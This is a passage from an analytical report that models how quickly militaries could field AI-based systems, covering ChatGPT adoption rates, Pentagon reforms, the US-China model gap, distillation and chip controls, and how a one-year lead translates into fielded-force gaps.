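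| Share of Americans | Predicted from earlier technologies | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | About 8 years | Just under 2 years |
| 30 percent | About 10.5 years | About 2.5 years |

ChatGPT therefore spread about four times as fast as the trend predicted. The comparison is rough, since the older data count households while the ChatGPT data count individuals. The fitted trends also include only technologies that eventually reached 70 percent of households. Most of those were consumer electronics that people had to buy and sometimes wire in, whereas anyone with a browser could try ChatGPT for free. Much of the use was also shallow, with only about 5 percent of users paying for a subscription in April 2025.

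This evidence shows that people quickly adopt a cheap product that needs no new equipment. GenAI.mil probably spread through the Pentagon for the same reasons, helped by orders from senior leaders. The evidence doesn't show that more capable AI speeds up adoption, because ChatGPT didn't help its users install it.

Another of Epoch AI's findings is closer to the military question. Among developers who pay for Anthropic's models through the service OpenRouter, nearly all use shifts to the newest model within two months. These users can replace an old model by changing little more than a setting. This supports part of the threshold argument, that AI which fits into existing arrangements spreads much faster than AI that needs new ones. But software can spread quickly without being highly capable or able to do a person's job. Epoch AI notes that half of eligible iPhones had a new version of Apple's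 operating system within about five weeks.

### Why the effect of AI is so hard to isolate

Between 2024 and 2026, almost everything that might affect fielding changed at once. The United States fought a war with Iran, abolished its main process for setting weapons requirements, reorganized its purchasing offices and cut its testing staff. Defense appropriations reached a record of roughly $1 trillion. One senior official in the Pentagon's AI office said a reorganization under the chief technology officer gave the office a chance to move faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

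A simple equation shows the problem. Let R stand for the combined effect of everything other than AI:

ln s = ε × ln(A/A₀) + R

Suppose an approval took 12 months two years ago and takes six now, so that s has doubled. At a doubling time of 131 days, the METR time horizon grew about 48-fold over those two years. The elasticity ε then depends entirely on what would have happened without better AI:

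| Approval time today without better AI | Implied elasticity ε |
|---|---|
| 15 months (staff cuts would have slowed it) | 0.24 |
| 12 months (no other effect) | 0.18 |
| 8.5 months (reforms would have helped) | 0.09 |
| 6 months (reforms explain everything) | 0 |

All four rows fit the same observed halving. Collecting more approvals from the same two years wouldn't help much if every office experienced the same reforms and progress in AI.

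Whether forecasters should try to remove the effect of reforms is also debatable. The Pentagon justified its 2026 strategy by pointing to the accelerating pace of commercial AI, so the reforms are partly a result of AI progress. Forecasters should separate out the reforms when estimating how much AI speeds up the work, but should arguably include them when predicting how fast militaries will field AI as it keeps improving. Nobody knows, however, whether the next breakthrough would prompt more reforms.

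The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Journalists and officials discuss Maven and LUCAS because they went well, while a classified program that stalled may never become public. The reported times cover different intervals, so their average would have no clear meaning. Google's same-day figure covers only access, LUCAS's record covers the time from contract to combat, and Ukraine's two weeks cover only testing and approval.

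### Data that could tell the three forms apart

A useful dataset would record individual stages of fielding efforts, such as one security approval or one flight-test campaign, rather than whole programs. For each stage it would need:

- the dates when the stage was ready to start, actually started and finished, so that waiting is separate from working;
- an estimate, made beforehand, of how long the stage would take without AI;
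- the best AI model that the people doing the work could use on each date;
- how much of the office's planned AI was already in regular use;
- any rules waived, tests skipped or extra money received;
- whether units went on to use the system, with cancelled programs included.

The Pentagon may already have some data on fielding delay, because its AI strategy required monthly reports on deployment speed and cycle times for the seven pace-setting projects. But officials picked those projects to go fast, so ordinary programs would have to report the same measures for comparison.

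With such data, the three forms make different predictions:

| Situation | Smooth decline | Threshold | Bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every office gets a slightly better model | Small gain everywhere | No gain, or a large one if the model passes the critical level | Gain appears as each office puts the model to use |
| Two offices have the same model, but one has more AI in use | Same speed | Same speed | The office with more AI in use is faster |
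| Frontier AI stops improving for a year | Speed stops rising | Speed stays where it is | Speed keeps rising until the planned AI is all in use |

The second row is probably the most informative, because both offices face the same frontier and the same national politics. However, well-run offices may adopt AI sooner and also work faster for other reasons. The Pentagon could address this by randomly choosing which offices get a new tool first, which would take little extra effort if it was going to introduce the tool in stages anyway.

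The dispute with Anthropic offers a natural experiment. Offices that relied on Claude lost it in 2026 for reasons unrelated to their own performance, while offices that used other models kept theirs. If AI was speeding up their work, the first group should have slowed down relative to the second. Switching models would also slow the first group for a while, so the comparison should continue for several months. A small difference would be hard to interpret, because the replacement models might have been nearly as good as Claude.

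A study needs more cases to detect a smaller effect. Suppose similar stages typically differ in length by a factor of about 1.6 for reasons unrelated to AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth cut in time, a study would need about 80 stages with the better AI and 80 without, but to detect a halving it would need only about nine of each. Major weapons programs are too few and too slow for the larger study, but security approvals, contract packages and software updates are numerous and often finish within months. A defense ministry could therefore estimate ε for its desk work fairly soon. Estimating ε for flight tests and factories would take years longer, and the desk-work estimate would be a poor substitute.

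## How the choice of form changes the forecast

Suppose two rival militaries want the same AI-based system. The leader starts fielding it today, and the rival gets the same AI a year later and starts then. Each has ten years of baseline work to do. For simplicity, assume units enter service in proportion to the work done, so a side that has finished 40 percent of the work has 40 percent of its planned force. All the numbers are illustrative, and the lags come from the formulas already given for each form.

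| Form | Leader finishes (year) | Rival finishes (year) | Rival's share fielded when leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 10 | 11 | 90% |
| Smooth decline (k = 0.5), both using the same frontier AI | 3.6 | 3.8 | 87% |
| Smooth decline, rival's speed-up a year behind | 3.6 | 4.6 | 53% |
| Threshold at year 3 for both, tenfold speed-up | 3.7 | 3.8 | 90% |
| Threshold at year 3 for the leader and year 4 for the rival | 3.7 | 4.7 | 27% |
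| Bootstrapping (b = 9), each side using its own fielded AI | 2.6 | 3.6 | 34% |

### What a one-year lead is worth

Shared AI tools shrink the leader's lead in time. Both sides work at the same pace on any given date, so the rival trails only by the work the leader did in its first year, when the pace was slowest. Under the smooth decline, that work is 13 percent of the total. The rival makes it up in about ten weeks because by then both sides are working six times as fast as today.

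With separate tools, the rival repeats the leader's course exactly one year later. When the leader finishes, the rival still has to do everything the leader did in its last year, which is 10 percent of the work under a constant lag, 47 percent under the smooth decline, 66 percent under bootstrapping and 73 percent with a threshold. The same one-year lead therefore means a much larger gap in fielded forces when fielding is fast. With a lag of zero, the leader would have its whole force for a year before the rival had any of its own.

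The leader is ahead by more than half the planned force for only about nine months with separate thresholds and about eight months under bootstrapping. Under the smooth decline, the gap peaks just below half. A large gap can also appear with little warning. In the threshold case, the leader is ahead by 10 percent from year 1 to year 3, the same as under a constant lag, so an analyst comparing the two forces would see nothing unusual until the final months.

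A rival could also catch up by needing less work, for instance through fewer rules or a simpler design. Under a constant lag, 10 percent less work is enough for a tie. With separate tools, the rival would need 47 percent less work under the smooth decline and 73 percent less with a threshold. Kyle Chan testified to a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, rather than to achieve AGI. If that focus makes China a better adopter, it helps China most when fielding stays slow.

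### How far behind China is

The best long-run estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, whose capabilities index combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to late 2025, every model at the frontier of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

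Other measures suggest that the best American and Chinese models are near parity. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7 percent. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a small percentage gap can represent many months of progress, especially near the top of a bounded scale.

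The gap also depends on the task. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It also failed to produce the most serious kind of software exploit in any of 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. These were preliminary tests on a few benchmarks. Still, hacking is one of the few capabilities a government could use almost at once, so this gap probably matters more to the military balance than a tie in web design.

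### Are the tools shared or separate?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come closest to being shared tools, because two rival militaries can get them on the same day. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, up from three in its previous estimate. But Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

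Converting index points into months is rough. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, but at the frontier's average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

Open weights also don't set an independent limit on how far China can fall behind, because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. They matter more for a third country with no leading AI developer of its own, which can use models a few months old without training any itself.

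China also benefits from American progress through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways to do this. Analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credit more efficient methods for China's progress, and Moonshot denies that it built Kimi K3 by distillation.

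Chinese military researchers also use the technique. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), one army intelligence and cyber unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. The unit published this work in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5, so shared tools can still reach a military very late.

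The two countries' tools now seem to be separating. American developers have made distillation harder, and a US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses its overseas computing. With releases a year apart, the average age of Moonshot's newest flagship would double from three months to six. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins, who in September called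 the gap "narrow and fragile".

Having the same model doesn't guarantee the same speed-up either, because a country with less computing power can run fewer copies of it. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Running fewer copies would hardly matter for drafting contracts, but it could matter a lot for simulating thousands of aircraft designs.

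The gap that matters is between the models each military's offices can use. It equals the gap between the two countries' best models, plus the rival's approval delay, minus the leader's. ChatGPT took nearly seven months from announcement to arrival on the Pentagon's platform. If a Chinese office could install a domestic model on the day of its release, a delay like that would cancel an American lead of the same length. No comparable figure for Chinese approval times is public, but the army unit's use of such an old model suggests that they aren't always short.

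Chinese tools improve roughly in step with American ones, perhaps four to nine months behind, so on balance neither of the simple assumptions fits. In the next table, the rival still starts one year later, but the gap between its AI and the leader's varies.

| Rival's AI behind by | Smooth: rival finishes (year) | Smooth: rival's share | Threshold: rival finishes (year) | Threshold: rival's share |
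|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 3.8 | 87% | 3.8 | 90% |
| 4 months | 4.0 | 74% | 4.1 | 60% |
| 7 months | 4.2 | 65% | 4.3 | 38% |
| 9 months | 4.4 | 60% | 4.5 | 27% |
| 12 months | 4.6 | 53% | 4.7 | 27% |

Under the smooth decline, a seven-month delay puts the rival somewhat closer to the separate case than to the shared one. With a threshold, the rival is much closer to the separate case, because the leader finishes only 0.7 years after the threshold. If the delay is longer than that, the rival is still working at today's pace when the leader finishes. At that point, a delay of eight or nine months is therefore as bad for the rival as a delay of several years.

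The degree of sharing is also partly a policy choice. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down, and divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. The same division matters for fielding. To the extent that a rival's speed-up comes from the leader's models, the leader can move the comparison towards the "separate" rows by cutting off access, except to open weights that people have already downloaded.

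### The parameter that matters most in each form

Each form has one input that deserves most of a forecaster's attention. In this table, the rival again has separate tools and is one year behind. Each row changes one thing from the original case.

| Form | Change | Leader finishes (year) | Rival's share when leader finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Baseline work from 10 to 20 years | 10 → 20 | 90% → 95% |
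| Smooth | Baseline work from 10 to 20 years | 3.6 → 4.8 | 53% → 57% |
| Smooth | Elasticity halved (k from 0.5 to 0.25) | 3.6 → 5.0 | 53% → 69% |
| Threshold | Speed-up from 10-fold to 100-fold | 3.7 → 3.1 | 27% → 21% |
| Threshold | Date from year 3 to year 6 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 27% → 54% |
| Bootstrapping | Feedback halved (b from 9 to 4.5) | 2.6 → 3.8 | 34% → 56% |
| Bootstrapping | Continuous delivery replaced by two equal batches | 2.6 → 5.9 | 34% → 0% |

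The constant-lag forecast depends only on the baseline lag, for which there are audited figures. The smooth form depends mostly on the elasticity, and the threshold form mostly on the threshold date. There are no audited figures for either, so the forms that forecast faster adoption depend on the most uncertain inputs.

Batch size is different because it is a decision, and outsiders can often read it in a delivery schedule. The last row shows 0 percent because the rival has nothing in service when the leader finishes. It has done almost half its work but is about a month short of delivering its first batch. Partial work on a warship also puts nothing in service, whichever form is used, because a ship that is 90 percent built can't fight.

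### Adding uncertainty about when the AI arrives

The uncertainty in a military adoption date comes from both the arrival date and the lag. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier, as a plausible window for AGI. If every date in that window were equally likely, the arrival date would have a standard deviation of 2.9 years. Weighting the table's lags of 10, 3.6, 3.7 and 2.6 years equally gives an average lag of 5.0 years and, by coincidence, the same standard deviation.

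If the AGI arrival date and the adoption lag are independent, the military adoption date has a standard deviation of 4.1 years. This is less than the sum of their standard deviations because an early arrival will sometimes coincide with a long lag. On these numbers, forecasters who report only their uncertainty about AGI would make their military forecast look about 30 percent more precise than it is.

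AGI's arrival date and the adoption lag are probably not independent, but it is hard to say whether the correlation is positive or negative. Fast AI progress would bring AGI sooner and also speed up fielding, so early arrival would go with short lags. A correlation of 0.5 would raise the standard deviation to 5.0 years. But a late arrival would give militaries more time to put weaker AI into their offices and factories, which would shorten the lag. At a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation falls back to 2.9 years.

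### Why the average misleads

Suppose the AI were certain to arrive at the start of 2030. The three fast forms predict that the force would be fielded in 2032 or 2033, and the constant lag predicts 2040. The equally weighted average is about the start of 2035, which none of the forms predicts. A defense ministry that prepared for 2035 would be one to two years late if any of the fast forms were right and five years early if the lag stayed constant.

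If a forecaster became more sceptical and gave the constant lag half the weight instead of a quarter, the average would move to late 2036. The two peaks would stay where they were, but a reader given only the average would see a modest revision to a single date. Reporting both peaks and the probability of each is more useful, as in "a 75 percent chance of two to four years, and a 25 percent chance of about ten".

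Lags between the two peaks are more likely than these four values suggest. With k = 0.08, roughly the rate that Merali's office experiment would imply, the smooth decline gives a lag of 7.3 years. A forecaster who considers a low elasticity likely should put more probability on the lags between the peaks. The peaks are sharpest for people who think that AI will either transform fielding or barely affect it, which are roughly the positions of the two sides in the diffusion debate.

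Uncertainty about when the AI will arrive can also hide the peaks. If it could arrive at any time from 2030 to 2040, the fast forms give adoption dates of about 2033 to 2043, and the constant lag gives 2040 to 2050. The combined forecast then has one broad hump with a long tail. The peaks separate again once the AI arrives, which is when a government would most need the forecast.

### Combining the forms

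Several forms can operate together. If improving frontier AI multiplies the speed-up from AI already fielded, the leader finishes in 1.6 years, sooner than with either effect alone. A rival that uses the same frontier AI but has to build up its own fielded AI finishes half a year later, and has only 23 percent of its force in service when the leader finishes. If the rival's frontier AI is separate as well, it finishes a full year later, and the share in service falls to 11 percent. Sharing frontier models therefore shortens the leader's lead in time but doesn't close the gap in forces, as long as each side's bootstrapping depends on its own equipment.

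Multiplying the two effects may count the same help twice, since the fielded AI is often last year's frontier model. The 1.6 years is therefore best read as a lower limit for these parameter values.

Other combinations have little effect. Adding a threshold at year 3 to the smooth decline brings the leader's finish forward by only about six months, because 70 percent of the work is already complete by then. The exact timing of a threshold therefore matters less if gradual progress is rapid.

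### Imposing a floor

A floor on the lag brings the forecasts from the different forms closer together. If five of the ten years are fixed and come at the end, the lag is 6.3 years for bootstrapping, 7.5 for the smooth decline, 8.2 for the threshold and 10 for a constant lag. The average of the four, 8.0 years, is then a fair summary. The two-peaked forecast is therefore mainly a problem for systems with a low floor, such as software and cheap drones.

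The effect on the gap between the two sides depends on what kind of delay the floor represents. Suppose the floor is a final two-year test campaign for the whole force, and the rival has separate tools. When the leader finishes, the rival is halfway through its own campaign. Whichever form is right, the rival has completed 90 percent of its baseline work by then, as it would under a constant lag, but it may have nothing in service until the tests end.

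If each aircraft instead spends two years in testing or training after it leaves the factory, both sides' deliveries arrive two years later. The gap in forces is as large as it would have been without the delay. So a floor doesn't always make a lead less valuable, even though it always makes the leader wait longer to benefit from it.

### Countermeasures, sabotage and the meaning of "more"

The comparison assumes that the rival wants to copy the leader's system, but it might do better to counter that system. In every row of the first table, a countermeasure that needs two years of baseline work would be ready before the leader finished, if the rival began work when it got the AI. The rival would have to know what it was countering, and some systems may have no cheap counter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites an argument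 by the political scientist James Fearon that countermeasures could defeat efforts, such as submarine tracking, to neutralize a nuclear deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. The paper also cites analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

Sabotage would change the dates directly and, like any fixed delay, would set the leader back most when it comes late. Under the smooth decline, a one-year stoppage at the beginning delays the finish by only 0.2 years, but one just before the end delays it by a full year, which is enough to eliminate the lead with separate tools.

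The model also leaves out how governments react to being behind. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a shifting balance of power could make states quicker to fight in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. A rival that expects to have 27 percent of its force in place when the leader has all of its own may decide that its best chance is to act before then. The two governments are also likely to misjudge the balance, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and they may disagree about who is ahead.

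How well a force uses the technology is missing as well. Two forces with the same drones and number of trained crews can fight very differently, and the one that fielded its drones more slowly may have used the extra time to work out better tactics.

Finally, a rival's share of fielded AI can differ from its share of military power. If power rose with the square root of the fielded share, a rival with 27 percent of the leader's AI force would have 52 percent of the power that force provides. If it rose with the square, the rival would have 7 percent. Neither calculation includes the two sides' existing weapons, which for the United States and China include nuclear ones.
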